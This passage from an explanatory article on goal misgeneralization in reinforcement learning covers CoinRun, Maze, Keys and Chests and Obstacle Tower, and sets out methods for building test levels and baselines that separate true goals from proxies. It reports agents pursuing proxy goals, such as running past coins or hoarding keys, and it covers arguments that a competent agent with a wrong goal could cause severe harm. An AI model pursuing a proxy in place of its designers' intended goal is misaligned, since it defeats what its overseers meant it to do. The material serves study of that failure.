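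Subtracting R_min removes only the reward that a policy can earn without seeing the screen. In CoinRun, an agent that sees the screen can earn the other half of the return by avoiding obstacles, without recognizing the coin. A policy that sees everything except the coin could therefore have a normalized return close to 1.

R_min depends on how large and how dangerous the levels are, as well as on how predictable the goal's position is, so a high R_min does not show that a game always puts its goal in the same place. Maze has an R_min of 4 on the hard setting and 5 on the easy one, about the same as CoinRun, although its cheese lies at a random spot. The smallest mazes are only 3 by 3, so a policy can reach the cheese by chance. Ninja always puts its mushroom at the end of the level, but its R_min on hard is only 2. In Leaper, the finish line always lies beyond a road and a river, and R_min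 is 1.5. A policy that cannot see the cars or the floating logs gains little from heading in the right direction.

### Where the 16 games put the reward

We have to look at a game's rules to tell whether it has a positional proxy like CoinRun's. We can sort the games roughly using the descriptions by Cobbe and colleagues.

| Where the reward lies | Games | What the agent is after |
|---|---|---|
| At the far end of the route | CoinRun, Leaper, Ninja | Coin, finish line, mushroom |
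| Along the route, with a larger reward for completing the level | Climber, FruitBot | Stars, fruit |
| In a place that varies between levels | CaveFlyer, Heist, Jumper, Maze, Miner | Friendly starship, gem, carrot, cheese, diamonds and then an exit |
| On many targets or moving ones | BigFish, BossFight, Chaser, Dodgeball, Plunder, StarPilot | Smaller fish, a boss, orbs, enemies |

In CoinRun, Leaper and Ninja, an agent can succeed by heading for the far end. Climber is a milder case. Its last platform always has a star and the others only sometimes do, so an agent that simply climbs will collect some stars but has to go out of its way for others.

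Varying the goal's position rules out proxies like "go right", but other proxies can still work. The cheese in Maze always has the same colour and shape, so an agent could be looking for either. Jumper's screen includes a compass that shows the direction and distance of the carrot, and an agent that follows it will find the carrot without knowing what a carrot looks like. In Heist, the player has to pick up keys before it can reach the gem, so an agent could come to value keys for their own sake. The ordinary held-out levels preserve all of these regularities.

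In Plunder, the player fires at enemy pirate ships, and a marker in the bottom left corner shows which colour to aim for. The player loses a lot of time for hitting a friendly ship. An agent that fires at everything would therefore score lower on ordinary levels, so Plunder's return tests part of the goal, which CoinRun's return does not. The mean over all 16 Procgen games combines both kinds of score, so it can rise because agents have learned to pick the right targets or because they have become better at surviving on the way to a fixed spot.

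### The locked doors in Obstacle Tower

In CoinRun the missing information is simple because an agent can fail in only a few ways. Obstacle Tower is a more realistic case, in which researchers saw where their agents failed but could only guess why. The agents that Juliani and colleagues trained on 100 towers never got past floor 5, where locked doors first appear. To continue, an agent has to find a key and take it to the door. The researchers suggested that the agents may have lacked a long-term memory, which would have let them remember which doors they had already found locked.

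That guess is reasonable, but the number of floors solved cannot test it. An agent will stop at floor 5 if it forgets where the locked door is, doesn't recognize keys, recognizes keys but cannot make the jumps to reach them, or has learned to go through doors and ignores keys. The dense reward in training rewarded both collecting keys and going through doors, and separate counts of these two rewards would have narrowed down the possibilities. Juliani and colleagues reported the agents' average total reward during training and the number of floors solved, without breaking the reward down by type.

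Pleines and colleagues later provided evidence against the memory explanation. Their network had no long-term memory either, yet it reached about floor 6 on average in new towers with familiar themes, and in some episodes it completed floor 9, the last one in these shortened towers. However, it received the previous two pictures along with the current one, and a separate input showed whether it was holding a key, so it did not need to remember picking one up. It still could not remember where it had seen a locked door.

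The agent's progress over time suggests that the earlier result could also be explained by too little training, rather than too little memory. The agent learned to reach floor 5 within about 10,000 network updates, stayed at that level for roughly another 10,000, and then slowly improved. Anyone who had stopped training during the plateau would have seen an agent unable to get past locked doors.

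Pleines and colleagues also watched the agent play, which taught them much more than the average floor it reached. Occasionally it took a direct path to the key and then to the exit. More often it walked through all the rooms it could enter and picked up the key by chance. It tried to pass locked doors without a key, sometimes the same door many times. Sometimes it ignored a nearby key in full view. It also tended to go through any door it found, even if this took it back to the start of the floor.

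Some of this behavior looks like pursuit of a proxy goal. On the first floors, an agent reaches the exit by going through doors, and opening them earns reward. An agent that had learned "go through doors" would behave much as this one did. But Pleines and colleagues did not test that explanation, and poor visual perception is another possible cause. One puzzle requires two precise jumps in a row to reach the key. On new towers, the agent solved it 33% of the time in the "Modern" theme, 30% in "Industrial" and never in "Ancient", although it had trained on all three. The puzzle requires the same amount of memory in every theme, so a lack of memory cannot explain the difference.

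The public contest did not settle whether memory helps either. According to Unity, Doug Meng's agent and the agent of a Finnish team called UEFDL both averaged 10 floors. Meng's agent used the last four pictures, while UEFDL's network included a long short-term memory unit, which carries information from step to step. But the two entries also used different learning algorithms, and UEFDL trained one model for floors 0 to 4 and another for floors 5 to 9, so that the second could specialize in finding keys. The equal scores therefore do not show that memory is useless.

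### What return can show

Held-out return does expose one serious fault, which is memorization. Cobbe and colleagues demonstrated this with an experiment that imitates the way researchers used to train agents on Atari games:

1. Put the levels of a game in a fixed order and start every episode on the first level.
2. When the agent completes a level, move it to the next one. When it fails, end the episode.
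3. After training, let the agent play levels in random order.

In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels of the sequence, though they rarely got beyond the 20th. Tests on random levels showed that they had learned almost nothing of general use. Someone who saw only the training scores would have thought the agents were making real progress.

The test worked because the agents relied on the same level always coming next, and the random levels broke that regularity. A memorized series of button presses fails on a new layout. The coin's position in CoinRun is also a regularity, but new layouts do not break it.

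If the designer's aim is to collect coins, return measures exactly that, and an agent that misses half of them is worth the same whether it dies or runs past. Return is therefore the right number for ranking agents on one fixed set of levels. It is less useful for predicting how they will do on other levels, where three agents with equal return on the first set can score very differently. If the designer in the invented example put the coins back at the end, the runner would collect nearly all of them, while the clumsy agent would go on dying.

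Return reveals more about how an agent failed in games with several rewards than it does in CoinRun. In FruitBot, the robot gains points for each fruit it collects and loses more points for each other object, and about half of the objects are fruit. An agent that collected everything would lose points on average, while one that touched nothing would lose none. A strongly negative return therefore suggests that the agent is running into the wrong objects, though it may be doing so only because it steers badly.

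CoinRun-Platforms, the variant with coins scattered over the level, has a finer reward, but its return still does not show why an agent left coins uncollected. Cobbe and colleagues report that agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.04 on those levels and 2.22 on new ones. The lower average can come from two coins in most episodes, or from many episodes with nothing and a few in which the agent cleared the level and earned the bonus of 9. Returns from single episodes would distinguish these cases, but would not show whether an agent that took two coins then died or stopped pursuing the rest.

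Procgen can record more than the return. According to its PyPI page, it reports at the end of each episode whether the agent completed the level. This is useful in games like CaveFlyer, where an agent can earn points by shooting targets without reaching the goal. It adds nothing in CoinRun, where completing the level and getting the coin are the same event. Users can also add their own measurements with a few lines of code. The page's example counts the keys the player holds in Heist. Keshari could have used this counter to check whether his Heist agents were gathering keys.

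### Comparing the risks of the two failures

The cause of a low score also matters because the two failures may not be equally dangerous. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization might be worse, because a competent agent can bring about many more situations than an incompetent one. If the competent agent's goal ignores what people care about, it has no reason to avoid harmful situations and can use its skills to reach states that are "arbitrarily bad". They write that an agent with a capability failure can only cause accidents.

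The argument depends on the environment having very bad states that skill makes easier to reach. The world of coloured spheres had such states, and the agent that competently followed the wrong leader collected repeated penalties. CoinRun has none, since the runner and the clumsy agent both get 0 when they fail, and running to the end of a level does no harm. The harm from pursuing a wrong goal also depends on the goal. An incompetent agent can cause a very serious accident if it controls something dangerous, so the argument concerns the worst that could happen and does not establish which failure will do more damage in practice.

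That also depends on how often each failure occurs. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this question in language models. They gave models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini the same science questions, programming tasks and safety questions many times over, usually at least 30 times each, and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". A value of 0 means that a model always fails in the same way, and 1 means that its errors are all inconsistent. In every task, incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, although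 the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

If they are right, the more dangerous failure is also the less common one. But consistent errors do not necessarily indicate a goal. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critical forum post, points out that a rock and a broken model that gives the same answer to every question both count as perfectly coherent. The post also objects that incoherence is only a proportion, so a model can have a high value while making hardly any errors, and the value does not measure how much harm those errors do.

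CoinRun makes the first objection concrete. Hägele and colleagues score programming tasks by whether the model's code passes each test, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Suppose someone scores a single CoinRun level the same way, with 1 for getting the coin, and the agent gets it with probability *p*. Then:

- bias² = (1 − *p*)²
- variance = *p*(1 − *p*)
- error = (1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*) = 1 − *p*
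- error-incoherence = *p*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*) = *p*, as long as *p* is less than 1

If the only recorded outcome is whether the agent got the coin, dividing its error into bias and variance cannot separate incompetence from pursuit of the wrong goal. An agent that gets the coin in 30% of its attempts at a level has an incoherence (the share of its error due to variance) of 0.3, whatever it does in the other 70%. An agent that always runs past the coin and one that always falls into the first pit both have an incoherence of 0.

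*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not support the paper's conclusion about the models, because a plausible hypothesis unrelated to the models would also explain the results.

Hägele and colleagues can measure bias only where there is a correct answer to compare with, which leaves out most open-ended goals. They believe the training objectives for their tasks were sound, but worry that with a badly chosen objective, bias would come to dominate as models improve. Bias can also arise when a model consistently departs from its training objective, and they expect this source to shrink as models become more capable. In CoinRun, however, the runner already collects nearly every coin in training, so further training on the same kind of level provides almost no signal to change its behavior.

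## Building test levels where the true goal and a proxy call for different behaviour

To find out whether an agent is pursuing the coin or the end of the level, a tester needs levels where the two are in different places. All the later tests start from such levels. The tester guesses a proxy goal that would have earned the agent its reward in training, then changes only what links that proxy to the true goal. In CoinRun, the tester moves only the coin. The obstacles, artwork and controls stay the same, so an agent that could handle them in training should still be able to in the test.

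In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues built several such tests from Procgen games. They write that goal misgeneralization requires training levels varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over, a proxy that roughly tracks the reward in training, and a test where the proxy and the reward call for different behaviour. They normally trained on 100,000 levels, at least ten times as many as it takes to close the generalization gap in Procgen, so memorization is unlikely to explain what their agents did.

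### Three modified games

| Game | Training levels | Test levels | True goal | Guessed proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin at a random place within reach | Get the coin | Reach the right-hand end |
| Maze | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere in the maze | Get the cheese | Reach the top right corner |
| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Open chests | Collect keys |

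Koch and colleagues trained their agent on CoinRun's unmodified levels and changed only the test levels, where it mostly ran past the coin. Any other agent trained on the unmodified levels could therefore have learned the same proxy.

For Maze, Koch and colleagues changed the training levels rather than the test levels. Procgen's Maze places the cheese at random, so "go to the corner" would not work there as a proxy. They created the proxy by fixing the cheese in the top right corner during training, then tested on the original game. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. This shows what can happen when a goal never moves in training, but it is not evidence that agents trained on the ordinary Maze pursue the wrong goal.

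Abdel Sadek and colleagues credit Evan Hubinger with proposing, in 2019, a navigation task with a location as the proxy. But in Hubinger's own sketch, the designer wanted the agent to reach a location, the end of the maze, and the proxy was a green arrow that marked the end of each training maze. An agent that followed the arrow to a new place would therefore fail his test, whereas one that followed the cheese to a new place would pass the test by Koch and colleagues. Koch and colleagues accept that it may seem unreasonable to expect an agent to pick the right goal when training never separated it from the proxy, and argue that this ambiguity makes the problem hard.

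### Widening the region where the cheese can be

Langosco and colleagues extended the corner maze by training 15 agents with varied cheese positions to see how far each would generalize. The first agent always had the cheese in the top right corner square, the second had it somewhere in the top right 2-by-2 squares, and so on up to 15 by 15. The full grid is 25 by 25.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested these agents again on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. The agents trained with cheese in the 1-by-1 and 2-by-2 regions did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5-by-5 squares. The agent trained with cheese in the 5-by-5 region, which covers 4% of the grid, often did. In test mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

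That figure depends on where the cheese was. The agent was less likely to go for cheese that was far from the corner, or far from the point where the route to the cheese leaves the route to the corner. A statistical model that used three such distances correctly predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The same network would therefore score better in a test that put the cheese mostly near the corner than in one that put it mostly in the opposite corner.

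Widening the region also changes which proxies work in training. With the cheese anywhere in a 5-by-5 region, an agent that went to the exact corner square and stopped there would miss much of the reward, while one that went to the region and then looked for the cheese would still get most of it.

### Keys and Chests

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace this game to a 2019 proposal by Matthew Barnett. Koch and colleagues built it from the Procgen game Heist. According to *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments*, a description of the Procgen software, the player in the original game must steal a gem from behind locks of three colours, and each key fits only locks of its own colour. In the modified game, any key opens any chest and is then used up. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens but not for picking up keys.

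An agent that perfectly follows the proxy in CoinRun or the corner maze gets the full reward in training. "Collect keys" is a looser proxy, because a key earns nothing until the agent takes it to a chest. It still works well when keys are scarce. In a training level with four keys and eight chests, for example, the agent can open at most four chests, so every key is worth fetching, and with so many chests around it will soon come across one. Koch and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned this proxy partly because it has more frequent chances to pursue it than to pursue the true goal.

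The test levels reverse the numbers, with eight keys and four chests. The agent can still open at most four chests, so four of the keys are useless. Koch and colleagues found that their agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game draws in the top right corner of the screen, while chests remained unopened. They describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

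Return is a poor measure of these detours. A chest adds the same amount to the undiscounted return whether the agent opens it early or late, and with γ at 0.999, a delay of 100 steps reduces its contribution to the discounted return by only about 10%. The agent's average return was still much lower on the test levels than in training, so it probably left many chests shut, unless the test levels also had fewer chests to open than the training levels had keys.

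Barnett had suggested checking more directly by comparing the trained agent with two hand-written ones, one that collects keys as efficiently as possible and one that opens chests as efficiently as possible. If the trained agent behaves more like the key collector, that is good evidence that it is pursuing the proxy, even though the proxy never perfectly matched the reward.

### Definitions of distinguishing levels

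Abdel Sadek and colleagues define exactly when the true goal and a proxy goal call for different behaviour. Let V_true(π, θ) be the expected discounted return of policy π on level θ under the true goal, and let V_proxy(π, θ) be the same under the proxy goal. They assume the policy can observe the level.

- **Non-distinguishing level**: every policy that maximizes V_proxy(π, θ) also maximizes V_true(π, θ).
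- **C-distinguishing level**: at least one policy that maximizes V_proxy(π, θ) has a V_true(π, θ) more than C below the best possible, where C is a constant of 0 or more.
- **Proxy-distinguishing distribution shift**: a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are C-distinguishing, with 0 ≤ α < β ≤ 1. All the other levels are non-distinguishing.

If C is 0, every level falls into one of the two classes. With a larger C, some levels belong to neither, because pursuing the proxy reduces the true return there, but not by enough to pass the threshold C.

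Two invented mazes, both open 3 by 3 grids, illustrate this. The mouse starts in the bottom right square and moves one square per step. Reaching the cheese ends the episode and gives a reward of 1 under the true goal. Under the proxy, the mouse gets a reward of 1 the first time it reaches the top left corner. With a discount factor γ of 0.999, a reward on step *d* is worth γ^(*d* − 1).

In the first maze, the cheese is in the top left corner. The best policies for the proxy reach that corner in four steps, the fewest possible, and collect the cheese as they arrive. Their return is 0.999³, or 0.997, which is the highest possible under both goals, so the level is non-distinguishing.

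In the second maze, the cheese is in the top right square, two steps straight up from the mouse. Here are three policies:

| Policy | Return under the proxy | Return under the true goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the top left corner and stay there | 0.997 | 0 |
| Go to the top left corner, then to the cheese | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| Go straight to the cheese | 0 | 0.999 |

The first two policies are equally good for the proxy, as long as their route to the corner avoids the cheese. One of them gets nothing under the true goal, so the level is C-distinguishing for any C below 0.999. The other loses only 0.004. The class is called "possibly proxy C-distinguishing" because the definition guarantees only that some policy that is optimal for the proxy does badly under the true goal. A particular agent that follows the proxy may still do fine.

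The definitions are deliberately asymmetric, covering only whether pursuing the proxy hurts the true goal, not the reverse. In a non-distinguishing level, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly already earns the highest return, so training can never discourage it from doing so.

In the ordinary CoinRun test, α and β are both 0 for the proxy "reach the right-hand end", so there is no shift of this kind. Moving the coin in the test levels leaves α at 0 and raises β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that even a positive α may not be enough to rule out a misgeneralized goal. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and a policy follows the proxy perfectly everywhere. The policy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average training return is within α of the best possible. In deployment it can fall short by more than β × C. With α = 0.01, β = 0.9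 and C = 0.5, the shortfall is at most 0.01 in training but can exceed 0.45 in deployment. They prove only that such a policy exists, and they varied α in experiments to study whether training will find it.

Keys and Chests fits the definitions only approximately. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built their own version, with 3 keys and 10 chests in one kind of level and 10 keys and 3 chests in the other. Even when keys are scarce, an agent that values them for their own sake will fetch some earlier than it should. When keys are plentiful, collecting them all usually lowers its return, but not if they all lie on the shortest route through the chests.

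### Goals that lie on the agent's way

Moving the goal at random does not always produce a useful test level. If the coin lands in a narrow passage that every route goes through, an agent running to the end of the level will pick it up and appear to be pursuing coins. Koch and colleagues saw their CoinRun agent run into coins by accident, so a tester has to work out how often an agent that ignores the coin would do this.

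The formal definition admits some levels that cannot show which goal an agent is pursuing. One example is a corridor with the mouse at one end, the corner at the other and the cheese in between. Touching the cheese ends the episode, so the mouse can never reach the corner, and every policy earns 0 under the proxy. Every policy is therefore optimal for the proxy, including one that stands still and gets no cheese, so the level meets the definition of a distinguishing level. But an agent that runs toward the corner will collect the cheese every time, just as an agent seeking the cheese would.

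Mini and colleagues used a criterion better suited to testing. They kept only mazes with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner split, which rules out mazes like the corridor. Their mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path to each. They also discarded mazes with the cheese in the top right 5-by-5 squares, where the agent had found it in training. Of 10,000 mazes with the cheese placed at random, 5,239 remained. Including the others would have overstated the agent's tendency to pursue the cheese.

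### Levels that nobody can solve

Koch and colleagues moved the coin only to places the character could reach. If some coins were out of reach, even a perfect agent would lose return on the test levels, and the loss would look like the agent's failure.

This effect can be large, as in the mazes by Abdel Sadek and colleagues. Their generator gives each square a 25% chance of being a wall and does not check that a route to the cheese exists. About 18% of the mazes with the cheese in the corner were unsolvable, compared with about 7% of those with the cheese in a random place. Both neighbours of a corner square are walls 1 time in 16, while all four neighbours of an interior square are walls 1 time in 256.

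These levels can hide a failure as well as create the appearance of one. A perfect agent would succeed in 82% of the corner mazes and 93% of the others. Suppose an agent succeeds in 82% of the corner mazes and 75% of the others. Its success rate falls by only 7 percentage points when the cheese is moved, but it has gone from solving every solvable maze to missing about a fifth of them.

A tester can avoid this by computing the best possible return for each level. In the cheese mazes, a standard shortest-path algorithm is enough. If the cheese is *d* steps away, the best return is γ^(*d* − 1), and if there is no route, it is 0. Keys and Chests takes more work because the agent can visit the objects in many different orders. For a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare all 21,600 orders in which the agent could collect three keys and open three chests without ever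 needing a key it doesn't have.

### Changes that make a level harder or stranger

A test level meant to change only the goal's position can also change the skill needed to reach it. Suppose a tester puts the CoinRun coin on a high ledge, which takes a kind of jump that the agent never needed on its way to the end of a level. An agent that had been pursuing coins all along might try the jump, fail and carry on to the right. It would then get the same score as an agent that ignores coins.

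One safeguard is to train a second agent on the changed levels, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did, and use its return as a guide to what return is possible there. If the second agent does well, the levels are playable, but the first agent may still have lacked the necessary skills, since it had no chance to practise them.

Another approach is to vary one feature of a level and keep the rest fixed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 122 levels with the same walls and starting position but the cheese in a different place in each, and mapped an agent's return for each position. The maps showed blind spots, positions where the agent failed to collect the cheese even though it did well with many others. An average over random mazes would have combined these failures with the successes, and with the effects of different walls, in a single number.

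Keys and Chests is harder to use as a controlled test, because changing the ratio of keys to chests changes the whole task. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents only on levels with many keys, those agents did worse on levels with many chests. So a drop in return after the ratio changes does not necessarily mean that an agent has learned to hoard keys. The test levels also let the agent hold more keys in its inventory than it could in training. When Koch and colleagues' agent ran toward the inventory display, it may have mistaken the pictures there for keys in the maze. That would be a failure of perception, but an agent would be unlikely to make this mistake unless it had learned to pursue keys.

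### Proxies nobody thought of

The most serious limitation is that a tester can only separate the true goal from proxies that someone has guessed. The definitions share this limitation because they classify a level with respect to one particular proxy. Moving the coin makes a level distinguishing for "reach the right-hand end" but not for "touch the round yellow thing". Koch and colleagues built another maze, with a yellow gem in training, to test whether the agent follows colour or shape.

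A failed test also has several possible explanations. An agent that runs past the coin could be heading for the wall at the end or just moving right. The key collector's detours fit both "collect as many keys as possible" and "collect all the keys first, then open the chests". These goals differ only in what the agent does once no keys are left, so a tester would have to watch the end of the episode. Mini and colleagues found mazes in which their agent went neither to the cheese nor to the top right corner, and neither of the goals they were comparing explains that.

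A tester may be able to search for distinguishing levels without first naming a proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use regret, which is the best possible return on a level minus the agent's return. Some of their training methods collect high-regret levels for the agent to practise on, and in most of their experiments this picked out distinguishing levels more often than chance. A tester could run a similar search on a finished agent and examine the levels where its regret is highest.

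The search can only find levels that the generator, or a program that edits its levels, can produce. If neither can move the cheese out of the corner, the search cannot expose the corner proxy, however long it runs. High regret, like low return, does not show how the agent failed, so the tester still has to look at what the agent did on the levels the search finds.

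## Counting how episodes end and comparing with an agent that ignores the goal

On levels with moved coins, a tester can count how the episodes end instead of only averaging the return. The clumsy agent, the hesitant agent and the runner in the invented example all had a return of 5, but they differ clearly in their counts of deaths, stalls and missed coins. These counts don't show how many of the collected coins the agent was pursuing and how many it hit by accident. To estimate that, researchers compare the agent with one that ignores the coin.

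### Sorting episodes by outcome

Some episodes fit more than one description, so a tester needs rules that apply in a fixed order. For CoinRun, these would work:

1. If the character touched the coin, count the coin as collected.
2. Otherwise, if the character reached the right-hand end at any point, count the end as reached without the coin.
3. Otherwise, if the character died, count a death.
4. Otherwise, count the agent as stuck.

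The order matters because an agent that misses the coin usually runs out of time at the end of the level, and would otherwise count as stuck. An agent can also jump over the coin, reach the wall and then come back for the coin, so the tester has to wait until the episode ends before counting a miss.

One way to summarize the counts is to compute how often the agent missed the coin among episodes in which it reached either the coin or the end. If it collected the coin in *c* of these episodes and missed it in *m*, that share is *m* / (*c* + *m*). It is 1/51, or 2%, for the clumsy agent, 4% for the hesitant agent and 48% for the runner.

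These rules can misjudge single episodes. An agent that runs past the coin and then falls into a pit is counted as a death, so the count of missed coins is too low for an agent that ignores the coin and sometimes dies. A tester can correct for this by also recording whether the agent had passed the coin before it died. An agent that tries to reach a coin on a high ledge, fails and carries on to the end is wrongly counted as ignoring the coin.

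### Moving the coin in 2% of training levels

Koch and colleagues used two of these counts to test how much training variety it takes to prevent goal misgeneralization. They trained a series of agents on CoinRun with the coin placed at random 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the time, then tested them with the coin always placed at random. They counted a capability failure if an agent died or got stuck before reaching the coin or the end, and goal misgeneralization if it missed the coin and reached the end.

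Goal misgeneralization became rarer as the share of moved coins rose, and most of the drop came with the first increase. In a comment on the forum post by jbkjr and Langosco, adamShimi noted from the chart that moving 2% of the coins cut the rate to about a third.

This is a large effect for such a small change. A runner that ignored every moved coin would lose at most 0.2 of its average training return of 10, and less in practice, because it would hit some of those coins anyway. PPO still mostly found a different policy, even though the extra reward was so small. With the usual 100,000 training levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels, so the agent had plenty of examples to learn from.

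adamShimi also found it interesting that so few examples were enough, given how much simpler "always move right" is than "find the coin". He asked whether the moved coins came up at random during training or all at the beginning or end. That would matter to anyone who wanted to repeat the result, because an agent that met all its moved coins at the end of training would have had less time to forget them. Koch and colleagues write that the coin was randomly placed a certain percentage "of the time", which suggests that the moved coins were spread over the whole of training.

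### Why the two failure rates cannot be added

The 2021 paper describes both rates as outcomes on levels with moved coins. In the 2022 conference version, Langosco and colleagues measured capability failures on levels of the same type as those in training and goal misgeneralization on the changed levels, so the two rates can't be added to get a total failure rate.

To get a full breakdown, a tester has to count all four outcomes on the same set of levels, because moving the coin can change how often the agent dies. Suppose an agent dies or gets stuck in 5% of ordinary levels and runs past the coin in 60% of levels with moved coins. These figures don't establish that it collects the coin in the other 35%. The agent might die less often on the changed levels, because a coin near the start can end the episode before the agent meets most of the obstacles. It might also die more often, if going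 for the coin leads it into places it never had to visit on ordinary levels.

The choice of levels also affects the answer to another question from adamShimi. He noticed that capability failures became more frequent as more coins were moved in training and asked why, but nobody in the thread answered. He guessed that the agent had seen enough moved coins to learn that it should do something more complicated than run right, but was not yet competent enough to do it.

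If the failures came from levels with moved coins, the rise in capability failures may not mean that the agent lost skill. On a fixed set of levels, the shares of all outcomes add up to 100%, so when an agent stops running past coins, some of those episodes become collected coins and others become deaths or stalls on the way to a coin. For example, if a coin is beside a monster, an agent that jumps over both and reaches the end has a goal failure, while an agent that goes for the coin and touches the monster has a capability failure. The second agent is closer to what the designer wanted, even though it has more capability failures.

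This explanation does not work for ordinary levels, where the coin is at the end and both agents need to go to the same place. More deaths there would mean that the agent had become less reliable at something it could do before. adamShimi's guess might explain that too, if learning about coins took up training that would otherwise have gone into avoiding obstacles. The difference could also be chance, since training the same kind of agent twice can give somewhat different results. A tester could separate these explanations by training several agents at each percentage and recording where on the level they die. If the extra deaths are close to the coin, the change of goal is the more likely cause.

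### An agent from another research group

jbkjr and Langosco also tested an agent that they had not trained themselves. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues had published it in 2020 with *Understanding RL Vision*, an article on what a CoinRun agent's network responds to. On levels with moved coins, it ran past the coin just as their own agent had done.

Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote the Procgen paper with Cobbe and colleagues, replied in the comments. He had "no doubt" that the CoinRun agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, not the coin. But he pointed out that his group had trained its agent on the original CoinRun, while jbkjr and Langosco had built their test levels from Procgen's version, which lacks the squares that show the character's velocity. The test had therefore changed both the coin's position and the information about velocity.

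This mismatch would be a serious problem if we had only the return, because an agent that misjudges its speed might miss jumps and lose reward. It is less serious given how the episodes ended, since missing speed information should lead to deaths and stalls, and it is hard to see why it would make an agent run safely to the end of the level without the coin. A cleaner test would run the same agent on Procgen's version, first with the coin in its usual place and then with the coin moved. Hilton noted that his group had published trained networks for both versions of the game, so a tester could also avoid the mismatch.

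### Making the coin invisible

An agent that ignores the coin should do equally well when the coin is invisible. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment in 2022, they tested this by hiding the coin but still rewarding the agent for touching it. The agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level got nearly the same average reward whether or not the coin was visible. The researchers concluded that it was hitting coins by chance on its way to the end. Langosco and colleagues also used an invisible coin as a baseline.

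The replication differed from the original in several ways, which makes the agreement between them more convincing. Shah and colleagues trained with V-MPO instead of PPO, and their network included a long short-term memory unit, while Koch and colleagues' network had no memory. An agent without memory that reaches the end and finds no coin has no record of passing one earlier. The agent with memory could in principle have gone back, but it typically ignored the coin as well. Shah and colleagues averaged their results over ten training runs and tested each trained agent on 1,000 episodes in levels it had not seen in training.

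Koch and colleagues moved the coin anywhere within reach in a small share of the training levels, whereas Shah and colleagues varied its position in every training level but within a limited range. They picked a horizontal position in steps of 10% of the level's length and dropped the coin from there until it landed on something solid. With a range covering the rightmost 20% of the level, the coin could be dropped at 80%, 90% or 100%, so it was away from the very end in about two thirds of the training levels, though never far from it.

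Agents trained with coins only in the last fifth of the level collected the coin wherever it was in the test levels, including the left-hand part, where they had never seen one. In the 2% experiment, the moved coins in the training levels could be anywhere the test coins could, so an agent might have learned to handle coins in each part of the level separately. The agents that saw coins only in the last fifth must have learned something that also worked elsewhere, and "go to the coin" is the simplest description of it.

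### A baseline that only moves right

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent on 100,000 ordinary *CoinRun* levels for 200 million steps, as Langosco and colleagues had done. They then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random position, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of them.

An agent that ignores coins can still pick up many of them in passing. To measure how many, Armstrong and colleagues wrote a policy that doesn't look at the picture and switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. It collected the coin in 55.50% of levels.

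They then tested two agents built with their own method, called ACE, for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation". The method tries to work out what the reward was for without receiving any reward on the new levels:

1. Train an agent on ordinary levels, where it learns which situations bring a reward.
2. Let it explore 50 levels with moved coins, mostly moving right, and save the pictures from the first 50 steps of each.
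3. Compare these pictures with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and produce two guesses about the reward. In CoinRun, one guess corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
4. Either give both guesses equal weight, which makes the "prudent" agent, or show a person one typical picture for each guess and let the person choose.
5. In the version with a human choice, train the agent for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen guess as the reward.

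The prudent agent collected the coin in 65.42% of levels, and the agent with the human choice collected it in 71.70%. The table compares all four agents. Its last column uses Procgen's normalization, and the standard errors are based on an assumed 50,000 levels per agent.

| Agent | Coin collected | Excess over rightward mover | Standard error of the excess | Normalized return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
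| Rightward mover | 55.50% | | | 0.11 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points | 0.31 points | 0.18 |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 points | 0.31 points | 0.31 |
| ACE agent with human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points | 0.30 points | 0.43 |

The prudent agent's excess over the baseline was 2.7 times the standard agent's, and the excess of the agent with the human choice was 4.5 times the standard agent's. These ratios make the improvement look larger than the coin rates do because little of the standard agent's coin rate remains after subtracting the baseline.

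### How certain the excess is

The standard error of a success rate *p* over *n* levels is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For the standard agent, the standard error is √(0.5913 × 0.4087 / 50,000), or 0.22 percentage points. The rightward mover has the same standard error if it also played 50,000 levels. If the two sets of levels were drawn independently, the standard error of the difference is √(0.22² + 0.22²), or 0.31 points. The excess of 3.63 points is almost 12 times as large, so luck in the choice of levels cannot explain it.

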